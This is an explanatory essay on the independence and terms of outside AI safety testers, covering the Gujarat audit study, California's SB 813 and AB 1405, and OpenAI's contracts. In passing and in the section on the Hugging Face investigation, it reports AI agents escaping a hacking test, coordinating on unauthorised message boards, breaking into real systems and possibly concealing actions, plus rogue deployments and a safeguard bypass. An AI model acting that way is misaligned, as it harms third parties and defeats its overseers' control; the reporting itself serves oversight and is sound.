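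The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible testers. He also pointed out that they had far less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, and that none of the planned assessments would check whether OpenAI kept its own safety commitments. Someone who hears only that OpenAI has independent evaluators could easily assume they check this.

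It is much harder to show that testing prevents regulation. The Trump administration might have left the industry alone even without outside testing. Such testing also did not stop California's attorney general from suing OpenAI in November over 80 alleged incidents of "loss of control", as ITPro reported.

Testers may also help improve a product they think nobody should build. Goodfire's work for OpenAI includes debugging training runs, and thezvi thought it looked a lot like contract work. Occasionally the testing itself does harm. In 2026 Irregular, a contractor, ran a hacking exercise that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a configuration error left it connected. The fictional target's name matched a real domain, and OpenAI disclosed that one of its models broke into the real website.

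Some people would refuse even if accepting had better consequences, because they don't want to be complicit. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist, George, who opposes chemical weapons but could get a job researching them. If George refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and make faster progress. On a simple comparison of outcomes, George should accept. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George's deepest commitments as just one more thing to weigh.

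A red-teamer is usually in a better position than George because they look for faults in a system rather than build it. The comparison is less favorable when the work is mostly product development, or when the tester knows that the developer will misrepresent the results, since lending their name would then help to deceive people.

Testers who have no moral objection to a job still have limited time. Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Testers may therefore have to turn down even respectable clients to work with developers of more dangerous systems.

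### Do evaluators reverse the burden of proof?

Some campaigners against superintelligence think evaluators should not test any developer's systems. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree widely about how likely that is and how to prevent it. The campaigners argue that a developer should therefore have to prove its research safe before continuing. Evaluators instead presume that development may continue until someone shows that a particular system is dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on the public.

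The campaigners also say that evaluations achieve little without laws that require developers to act on the results, and that the work draws money and talented people away from campaigning for such laws. They add that evaluators depend on developers for access and therefore hesitate to criticise them, so the evaluations mostly give developers free public relations.

METR acknowledges this dependence in its 2026 report, saying that it offered companies the silent exit and challenged relatively few redactions because it needed good working relationships with them. In some cases it also left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. However, the companies had no right to veto the report. METR concluded that AI agents inside them could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission,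 though not ones that would be hard to shut down. The campaigners seem to be right that dependence affects what evaluators publish, but wrong if they mean that evaluators publish nothing damaging.

Defenders of evaluation reply that AI is more regulated than the campaigners suggest. The European Union, South Korea and several American states have passed AI laws, and some defenders say evaluators' work helped. But in September 2026 NPR reported that no law yet required third-party evaluations. The EU only recommends them to large developers.

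A better reply is that evaluators are building the capacity that stricter laws would need. Lawmakers can more easily require a test that people already know how to run. A government that suddenly made outside testing compulsory would need trained testers, tried methods and secure ways to give testers access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR evaluates models partly to try out such arrangements. Defenders compare this with drug regulation. A public outcry led Congress to require drug makers in 1962 to prove that new drugs worked, but Congress could also build on an existing agency and rules.

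This reply depends on the laws being passed. If voluntary testing persuades politicians that they needn't legislate, evaluators are building capacity that nobody will use. Both sides can cite California's SB 813, which will recognise outside verifiers but keeps their use voluntary.

The burden-of-proof argument is a much stronger objection to treating a test that finds no problems as permission to proceed than to testing itself. If developers had to prove their systems safe, someone independent would have to check the proof, and they would need much the same skills as a red-teamer. A tester can also work for a developer now while supporting a law that would put the burden of proof on developers.

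Honest reassurance could also do harm, because someone who learns that today's model cannot cause a catastrophe may stop paying attention before the next model arrives. Testers can reduce this risk by saying how quickly their results are likely to go out of date. Withholding reassuring results altogether would give people less reason to believe the alarming ones.

### "Someone worse will do it"

People often justify distasteful work by saying that if they refuse, someone worse will do it. An example with invented numbers shows when this argument is good.

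Suppose a respected tester who accepts the work has a 20% chance of finding a fault that the developer then fixes, and the fix would prevent 30 units of harm. The expected benefit is 0.20 × 30 = 6 units. Suppose accepting also creates a 10% chance that the label "externally tested" blocks a better measure, such as a law requiring independent tests, which would have prevented 40 units. The expected harm is 0.10 × 40 = 4 units. Accepting therefore has a net expected benefit of 2 units compared with refusing.

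If the respected tester refuses, the developer may hire a weaker substitute with only a 5% chance of producing a fix. The substitute's expected benefit is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, but the label still subtracts 4, for a net of −2.5. If nobody replaces the tester, there is no fix and no label, so the net is 0. The respected tester should accept in either case.

If the respected tester's chance of a fix falls by half to 10%, perhaps because the developer allows only a few days, accepting is worth 3 − 4 = −1.

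| Respected tester's chance of a fix | Accept | Refuse, and nobody steps in | Refuse, and the substitute steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +2 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 10% | −1 | 0 | −2.5 |

In the second row, the right choice depends on how likely the substitute is to do the work. If nobody else would do it, the tester should refuse, because 0 is better than −1. If the substitute would certainly do it, the tester should accept, because −1 is better than −2.5. When the tester is unsure, refusing has an expected value of −2.5 times the chance that the substitute steps in, so accepting is better only if that chance is above 40%.

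Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator suggests that developers can look beyond the specialist non-profits. NPR reported that Accenture also had a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to companies. A red-teamer who refuses work therefore has less reason to assume that the developer will find nobody else, though none of this shows that Accenture's work is worse or that any specialist had refused.

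The example also assumes that the substitute's label is as persuasive as the respected tester's, which is doubtful. A famous evaluator is more likely to reassure a politician than an unknown firm is. If the substitute's label had only a 5% chance of blocking the better measure, the label's expected harm would be 2 instead of 4, and the substitute's result would be −0.5. The respected tester, at −1, would then do more harm than the substitute despite being twice as likely to produce a fix, so the testers with the best reputations have the most reason to doubt this argument.

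The answer can also change because the tester's time is limited. In the original example, with a 20% chance, accepting is worth +2. If the tester could spend the same month at another developer for +3, they should go there if nobody else would take the first job. But if the substitute would take it, going elsewhere yields 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, which is less than 2, so the tester should accept the first job.

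This comparison does not account for complicity. If a substitute is certain to step in and the substitute's label would be as persuasive as the tester's, the label does the same harm whether the tester accepts or refuses, so it does not affect the comparison. Accepting is then justified if the tester is even slightly better than the substitute, however bad the project is. Anyone who thinks, as Williams does, that people are specially responsible for their own actions will want some limit on this reasoning.

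### What if testers refuse together?

Suppose three equally good testers each have a 10% chance of producing a fix. Each can reason that if they refuse, one of the others will accept, so the result will be −1 either way. All three might be right, partly because they all believe someone else will do the work. But if all three refused and nobody else could do it, the result would be 0, which is better.

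A joint refusal can also do more harm than good. If the weaker substitute is outside the group and takes the job, the result falls to −2.5. The group could limit the damage by explaining publicly why it refused, rather than refusing quietly. If the substitute's label then had a 2% chance of blocking the better measure instead of 10%, it would subtract only 0.8, and the result would be 1.5 − 0.8 = +0.7.

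Testers may gain more if they use a joint refusal as a bargaining tool. If their refusal persuaded the developer to allow enough time to restore the 20% chance of a fix, the result would be +2, the best in the example. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms, partly because the companies deal with testers one at a time. A developer that wants a respected tester's name would find it harder to dictate terms to all the respected testers at once. Testers who compete for business would need to check that competition law allows such an agreement, though.

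AEF-1 could be a starting point, since several evaluation organisations have already adopted it. So far it seems to have helped evaluators more with disclosure than with bargaining. SecureBio used it to tell the public how little time it had been given with GPT-6 Astra, but it had still accepted the job and narrowed its assessment to fit that time.

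## Does it matter who chooses and pays the tester?

Developers can almost dictate terms to testers, partly because a developer normally chooses its own tester, often pays the fee, and can choose somebody else next time. Factories and bond-issuing companies have also long hired their own assessors, and economists have measured how this affects the assessors' honesty.

### Shopping for a lenient tester

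A developer can make a clean report more likely without bribing anyone. It can read testers' past reports and hire one who tends to find little, or ask several testers how they would approach the job and pick the one whose methods are least likely to find problems. If it drops a tester after a harsh report, other testers will notice, and those who want regular work will have a reason to become known as easy to deal with.

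Shopping around for a favourable report can work even if every tester is honest and careful. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a serious fault and any competent tester has a 60% chance of finding it. If the developer hires one tester and the report is published whatever it concludes, there is a 40% chance that it will be clean. If the developer quietly hires three testers who work independently, and releases only the most favourable report, that chance rises to 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%.

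A duty on testers to accept every client would not stop developers from shopping for a lenient tester. The cab-rank rule binds barristers but leaves clients free to choose, which suits the Bar because clients are supposed to pick the advocate who will argue best for them. Under a similar rule for AI, the strictest tester would have to accept every developer that asked, but developers could avoid asking. The rule might even make shopping easier, because if a developer dismissed a tester over an unwelcome finding, the next tester it approached would have to take the job. Testers could no longer discourage such dismissals by refusing to replace a colleague.

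### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat, India, has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what would happen if the factories no longer chose or paid their auditors.

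Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, even though the existing system had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify any that cheated, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

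The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, they put a randomly chosen half of the plants under a reformed system with four new features:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work and left a modest profit.
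- Staff from engineering colleges checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by making unannounced visits and measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. The study calls these visits *backchecks*.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

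Late in the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors that this could happen. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported under each system with what actually came out of the chimneys and pipes.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for dust and similar particles from boiler chimneys. The backchecks put the figure at 59%. Auditors had a habit of reporting readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean:

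| Share of particle readings just below the limit | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the ordinary system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some remained under the reform, as the gap between 39% and 14% in the table shows.

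Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned them to than at plants that had hired them, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors. This suggests that recruiting testers of good character may not be enough.

Factories in the reformed system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from honest audits. When the regulator found a plant emitting more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or had the electricity cut off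 over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for plants that exceeded the limit by less than 50%.

The evidence about pollution is weaker than the evidence about honesty. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Part of the difference in average pollution also comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the ordinary system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction in pollution shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

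Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one. They think the changes depended on one another. Auditors could keep a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checked it. Backchecks would be a weak incentive if factories could still seek out lenient auditors, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of an audit. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped just as the accuracy bonuses began, which is some separate evidence for paying by accuracy, but the researchers did not randomise the bonuses separately. The study also doesn't show that changing who paid the auditors would have been enough by itself.

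The researchers tentatively estimate the reform's benefits at $7,300 per plant and its costs at $1,300. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the people doing the backchecks began to collude with the auditors.

### What happened when bond issuers began to pay?

Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, provide better evidence about the effect of payment alone. Investors used to pay for the ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and its rival S&P did the same in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds between 1971 and 1978.

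While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general change in the bond market can't explain this, because it would also have affected Moody's ratings of the same bonds.

S&P raised its ratings by about a fifth of a rating category on average. That lowered the interest on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. Jiang and colleagues report that S&P raised ratings only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, because the agency could expect higher fees or the borrower had weaker credit.

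*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, which examines the same switch, suggests a more innocent explanation, that a company with a contract may tell the agency more about its business. The study found that more optimistic ratings from agencies paid by issuers predicted higher profits later, which is hard to explain if the agencies were only flattering their clients. Both explanations could be partly true. Borrowers with weak credit had the most reason to press for a better rating, but some may also have had good news that outsiders couldn't see.

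More recent ratings don't show a simple effect of payment either. In *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou (2025) compared three agencies paid by issuers with Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors. Of the three, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. The agencies differ in many ways besides who pays them, so the 1974 switch is a better test of what payment does. Still, S&P's record suggests that an agency can be paid by the issuers it rates and remain comparatively strict.

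### How much of this applies to AI?

AI testers have similar reasons to be lenient, and some others. Few companies develop the most advanced models, so losing one client can be very costly. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) worry about testers who rely on regular contracts from a single developer. They also point out that many skilled testers come from AI companies and may still own shares they cannot yet sell, and that a tester may hope to work for the developer later.

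It would be harder to check an AI tester's work than a pollution reading. An inspector can measure the dust from a chimney against a legal limit, and a second inspector can repeat the measurement ten days later. A red-teamer searches for failures, and two good teams may search in different places. A second team can reproduce a failure that the first team reported, but if it finds one that the first team missed, the first team may have been lazy or unlucky. A regulator would probably need to compare many engagements to tell which.

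Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical paper, Rahman (2012), whose proposal might suit AI better than factories. Rahman proposed that whoever employs a monitor should sometimes secretly change what is being monitored and see whether the monitor reports the change. An AI regulator could have a known fault planted in a copy of a model and see which testers found and reported it. Testers who never found planted faults would be poor choices, however favourable their other reports were. This would measure skill as well as honesty, but only for the kinds of fault that someone had thought to plant.

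Random assignment would also need changes to suit AI testing. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, and they all did much the same job. AI testing has a few dozen organisations with different specialities, so an unrestricted draw might assign virologists to test a model's hacking skills. It would be fairer to draw only from testers qualified to examine a particular risk, but for some risks there may be only two or three. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better where an auditor has to learn a client's books. The same is probably true of AI testing, because testers need time to learn a developer's internal systems.

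The biggest difference is that the law required the factories to submit audits. A plant that submitted none risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, although about three in ten still didn't submit one. A developer in a voluntary scheme could leave if it was assigned a strict tester.

### Paid and unpaid testers

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either by paying them directly or by covering the cost of using its models, though some decline. The company says that no payment depends on the results. That rules out the crudest arrangement, paying testers only for a clean report, but testers can still hope for another contract, and OpenAI decides whom to invite.

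METR takes no payment from developers for its independent assessments, so it has no fee to lose. But it still needs models, documents and staff time that only the developer can provide, and its computing can be expensive. According to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 in free OpenAI credits, which METR spent on a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack.

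An unpaid tester could be as dependent on a developer as a paid one, because both need access to its models. METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations with developers affected what it challenged and published. Access may matter more than money, since a tester who loses a fee can look for another client or a donor, but only the developer can give access to its unreleased models.

Refusing payment still helps, though this objection shows that it isn't enough. Paid testers have two reasons to please the developer, payment and access, while METR has only access. Free credits are also less tempting than cash if the tester can use them only for the investigation. They are a problem mainly when a tester can't afford the next investigation without them.

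Testers who refuse developers' money need another source of funding. Koivula and Tlaie describe philanthropic funding as unpredictable and too small for the number of assessments now needed. If the most scrupulous testers can't replace the money they refuse, they will do fewer tests, and developers may turn to less scrupulous firms. A small non-profit that charges a fixed fee and publishes its sources of income might do more good than one that charges nothing and can examine only one model a year.

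A guaranteed right of access would protect a tester's independence more than working unpaid would. If the developer can withdraw access after a bad report, even an unpaid tester depends on the developer's goodwill.

### Could a common fund pay for testing?

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the testers. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They put that spending at $19 billion to $100 billion for each of the leading companies in 2025, which would make each contribution about $10 million to $50 million. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could bring the first members together and provide the initial money, while an independent non-profit ran the fund.

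Testers would work with a company only for a set period. They would also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

The fund would choose and pay the tester, the two decisions that matter most for shopping. A single company that disliked a tester's report could no longer cut off the tester's income or choose a replacement. However, the companies might all prefer lenient testers, and the fund would depend on their money. An independent board would help only if the companies could not cut their contributions when they disliked its choices. A strict tester might also be worse off if the fund controlled most of the available work and decided not to hire that tester, who would then have few other possible clients.

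A fund would also need its members to promise in advance to admit whichever tester it sent, because the fund alone would not solve the problem of access. Koivula and Tlaie accept that assessors need enough access, and suggest secure environments where they could examine a model without exposing the company's secrets.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. In the meantime, they would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and impose a waiting period on people moving between developers and auditors. They also want standard terms of engagement, to prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

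Standard terms would stop a developer from choosing the tester who accepts the most restrictive contract, but the developer could still choose the one with the weakest methods. Disclosure could help if it were extended to every tester the developer had hired, including those whose reports it never used. The public would then know, for example, if a developer that published one clean report had commissioned three.

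Brundage and colleagues also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Governments would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could also run checks like Gujarat's backchecks. Without them, the threat of losing accreditation would do little to prevent false reports. Gujarat's regulator could already strike off dishonest auditors, but false reports were still common.

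### What do the new rules say about independence?

California's two new laws allow developers to pay their assessors. Under the text of SB 813 in CalMatters, the independent verification organisations that the state will designate may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the companies they assess. They may not agree to terms that make the payment or its amount depend on the results, a rule OpenAI says it already follows. The state agency must also consider whether the organisation is free of the company's control and does not depend on it for operations or management.

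An earlier draft also ruled out *financial* dependence. The final version drops that word from the test and requires the organisation to manage conflicts of interest so that financial relationships do not affect its judgement. This is a large concession, because an organisation that got most of its income from one developer could hardly have met the earlier wording but might qualify under the final version if it convinced the agency that its safeguards worked. Each designated organisation must report every year any changes in its funding that bear on its independence, so the agency should at least learn about a growing reliance on one client.

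AB 1405, the law on registering AI auditors, similarly provides that reasonable pay for an audit is not by itself a forbidden interest, according to the text in CalMatters. The law is stricter about jobs. An auditing firm may not assign anyone who worked for the audited company in the previous 12 months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The person doing the audit may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit.

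An early version of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law has no such waiting period, so an auditor could finish an audit, apply to the company, and start work there within days. Brundage and colleagues' proposal would prevent this by making auditors wait before joining a company they have audited. It would also make former employees wait before auditing the company.

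Neither law regulates how a company chooses its assessor. A developer in California will be able to interview several registered auditors and hire the one it expects to be most lenient, as long as that auditor meets the independence rules. Gujarat's experience suggests that certification and the threat of removal may not be enough to keep auditors honest in such a market. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. The agency has another year to write the criteria, and could use that time to ask applicants how they win clients as well as how much they charge.

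The safety steps that six AI companies announced with President Trump in September 2026 are voluntary, so a company that disliked an auditor's conclusions could presumably look for another auditor.

The European Union is working on more detailed standards. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can show that they comply with the AI Act and, according to Koivula and Tlaie, specifies when they need an independent assessment. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, planned for 15 July, on how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be when developers engage them. The workshop was meant to inform future requirements for evaluators of models that pose "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the most serious large-scale dangers.

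Those requirements would apply to evaluators that developers had chosen. Article 92(3) of the AI Act separately lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. A developer could not pick a lenient tester in that case, because the Commission would choose.

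## On what conditions should a tester accept or decline the work?

Most external testers still work for developers that chose them, so the terms of the engagement have to protect their independence. Before accepting, a tester needs to know what they will be able to examine and free to publish. They also need to be honest about whether they can do the work safely. In 2026, AI models got into real organisations' systems during some tests of hacking ability.

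### What OpenAI's contracts restrict

Developers rarely publish their contracts with testers, so the study *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) had to judge evaluators' access and independence from outward signs. OpenAI made a partial exception in November 2025, when it published excerpts from its agreements with outsiders who assess its models before release.

The confidentiality clause requires assessors to keep secret whatever they learn about OpenAI's business, products and research, as well as their own results and the terms of the agreement. It exempts information that is already public through no fault of the assessors, that they already had, or that someone else rightfully gave them. Under this clause alone, assessors could not tell readers what they found or what restrictions they had worked under.

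The publication clause restores some of this freedom. Assessors may use their results for research, academic publication or education if the use is not commercial, reveals nothing confidential without advance written permission, and has OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after such a review. But the published wording does not limit OpenAI to those two grounds for refusal, and it sets no deadline for responding. A delay could do as much damage as a refusal, because findings about a new model are most useful around its launch.

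OpenAI's confidential information includes its "Non-Public Models" and their outputs, and the definition covers every version that the public does not yet have on the date the assessor wants to publish. If an assessor finds a serious fault in an early version in March and OpenAI releases a later version in May, the finding stays confidential because the early version is still non-public. The assessor would have to repeat the test on the released version and, under the publication clause, would still need OpenAI's approval to publish the new results.

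Another excerpt is less restrictive. It uses different names for the parties, so it probably comes from a different agreement. It lets researchers include results from a generally available version in non-commercial publications without OpenAI's approval. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and a developer will usually have replaced the model by then. Testers may also disclose what a law or court order requires if they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. A tester who is offered an OpenAI contract should check which of these wordings it contains.

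These terms may be acceptable for a private test meant only to help OpenAI fix faults. They are a bigger problem if OpenAI summarises the test in a system card, because an assessor who thinks the summary is misleading needs OpenAI's permission to correct it.

### Six days at OpenAI

The testers who investigated the Hugging Face attack got better terms on disclosure but accepted severe limits on scope. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse how its agents had escaped from a hacking test in July 2026 and carried out the attack, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, did the work, and they describe their terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

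On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
- What instructions did the agents receive?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the hacking test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

METR had already proposed questions much like the first six for any investigation of this kind. OpenAI added the one about the hacking test.

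OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material the investigators reviewed came from 7 July or later. OpenAI staff had disclosed at a security conference that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The scope excluded events before 26 June and after 13 July, as well as the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators also agreed not to examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

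About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that the investigators could not query, so they could not put the model back in the same situation, change one thing and see whether it still misbehaved. OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't use the model either. The investigators could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems themselves, and they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

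The visit was originally planned for two days. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, partly to deal with gaps in the data that they had noted in their drafts. For the last visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, found by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check how complete their data was without relying on OpenAI's word, the investigators chose 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

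OpenAI agreed at the outset that Wijk and colleagues could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. The private version of their report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. They could publish only thirty and had to paraphrase some of the others. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and they made some changes in response.

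The report opens with a statement that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Readers cannot see what OpenAI removed, so they have to trust the investigators on this. The statement is still useful. OpenAI could remove evidence, but if the investigators thought this had made the report misleading, they could have qualified the statement, and readers would have known that something important was missing.

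### Was the investigation independent?

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to the six days on site and to how much of the analysis the investigators delegated to AI agents. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI. The delegation was a weakness. The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. But many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (pieces of words), so three people could not have read them all in six days.

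Other critics objected to the dates the investigation covered. They argued that an investigator has to see how the agents began to communicate to explain the attack, and that the team should have withdrawn and said why if OpenAI would not extend the period. The report does contain some earlier evidence. At the investigators' request, OpenAI shared the transcript of an agent that had gained administrator access to one of the company's systems on 26 June. That agent had already come across a message board, which supports the critics' view that the relevant events began before the period under investigation.

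The choice of questions probably protected OpenAI more than the dates did. Forlini reports that the company did not know its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later. Many people would want an outsider to explain how OpenAI missed the breach, but the investigators had agreed to study the agents and not the company's safeguards. Their report is therefore independent evidence of what the agents did, but not of whether OpenAI is now safe.

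Wijk and colleagues acknowledge, as METR had in its Frontier Risk Report, that they wanted developers to stay willing to bring in outsiders, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions.

But if the investigators had refused, the public would have had to rely on the reports that OpenAI and Hugging Face each published. Hugging Face had evidence from its own systems, but OpenAI held the transcripts of the agents' reasoning. According to Forlini, OpenAI's report omitted the specific prompt that its researchers had given the agents. The investigators' complaints about missing data also led OpenAI to eventually give them about four times as many transcripts as they started with, which they could not have got if they had refused the work.

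I think this defence of limited reports holds only if readers can find out what the limits were. The investigators were right to accept the work because they could list the questions and dates that OpenAI had excluded. If OpenAI had kept the scope secret, readers could easily have mistaken the same findings for a full investigation of the company.

### What better terms look like

METR had secured stronger publication rights a few months earlier. The four companies in its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report could not veto publication, whereas METR previously had to submit certain reports for approval. The companies showed METR their models' raw reasoning and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. METR also chose to assess the companies over a fixed period instead of testing one new model, so it did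 not have to finish before a launch.

The terms on redaction were weaker. Each company could remove or anonymise its own non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR admits that this judgement was subjective.

AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluators, is meant to spare testers from negotiating everything from scratch. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, Transluce, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the European AI Office has endorsed AEF-1's key provisions.

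SecureBio has published an account of how it applies the standard. It asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the public release, and for another without safety filters so that it can measure what the model could do if someone got around them. It chooses its own methods and controls the writing of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can identify confidential business information for redaction, but they may not conceal poor performance or unfavourable findings. SecureBio also says publicly when its access was inadequate.

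A case from April 2026 shows why testers should ask for the final version. UK AISI's experts found a general way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI says it has fixed the problem and that its own external red-teaming confirmed the fix. But UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The institute therefore could not tell the public whether the released product still had the fault.

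SecureBio also forbids developers from training their models on its tests, and keeps some questions entirely private so that it can notice if a model does suspiciously well on the others. A model's score on a test it has trained on may reveal little about how it will behave elsewhere. A good test of dangerous biological knowledge could also help teach that knowledge. SecureBio reserves the right to decline an evaluation if the protections against harmful use of its tests are inadequate.

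Because standard terms don't show how much confidence a particular assessment deserves, Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At Level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At Level 2, they get more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, a standard that The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes as "treaty-grade". Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

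A tester could agree on a level before accepting the work, and refuse to let the developer advertise a higher one. A level would not replace a description of the scope. The Hugging Face investigators checked OpenAI's data rather than simply trusting the company, but they studied a single incident and could not examine the whole company. No single number would describe that work well.

Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to come with the conditions under which it remains valid, and to expire when those conditions no longer hold. This would be a useful contract term, because otherwise a developer could keep citing a favourable report after changing the model.

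### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. An evaluator who works among the staff can follow a model through training and ask about things that would never appear in a finished product. The two companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The dispute is hard to settle because the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and important evidence about a model's risks.

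By mid-October Anthropic was developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | What evaluators can examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow questions | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More of the company's information | Anything, subject to redactions they can challenge in public |
| 3 | Roughly what an employee can see | Similar to tier 2 |

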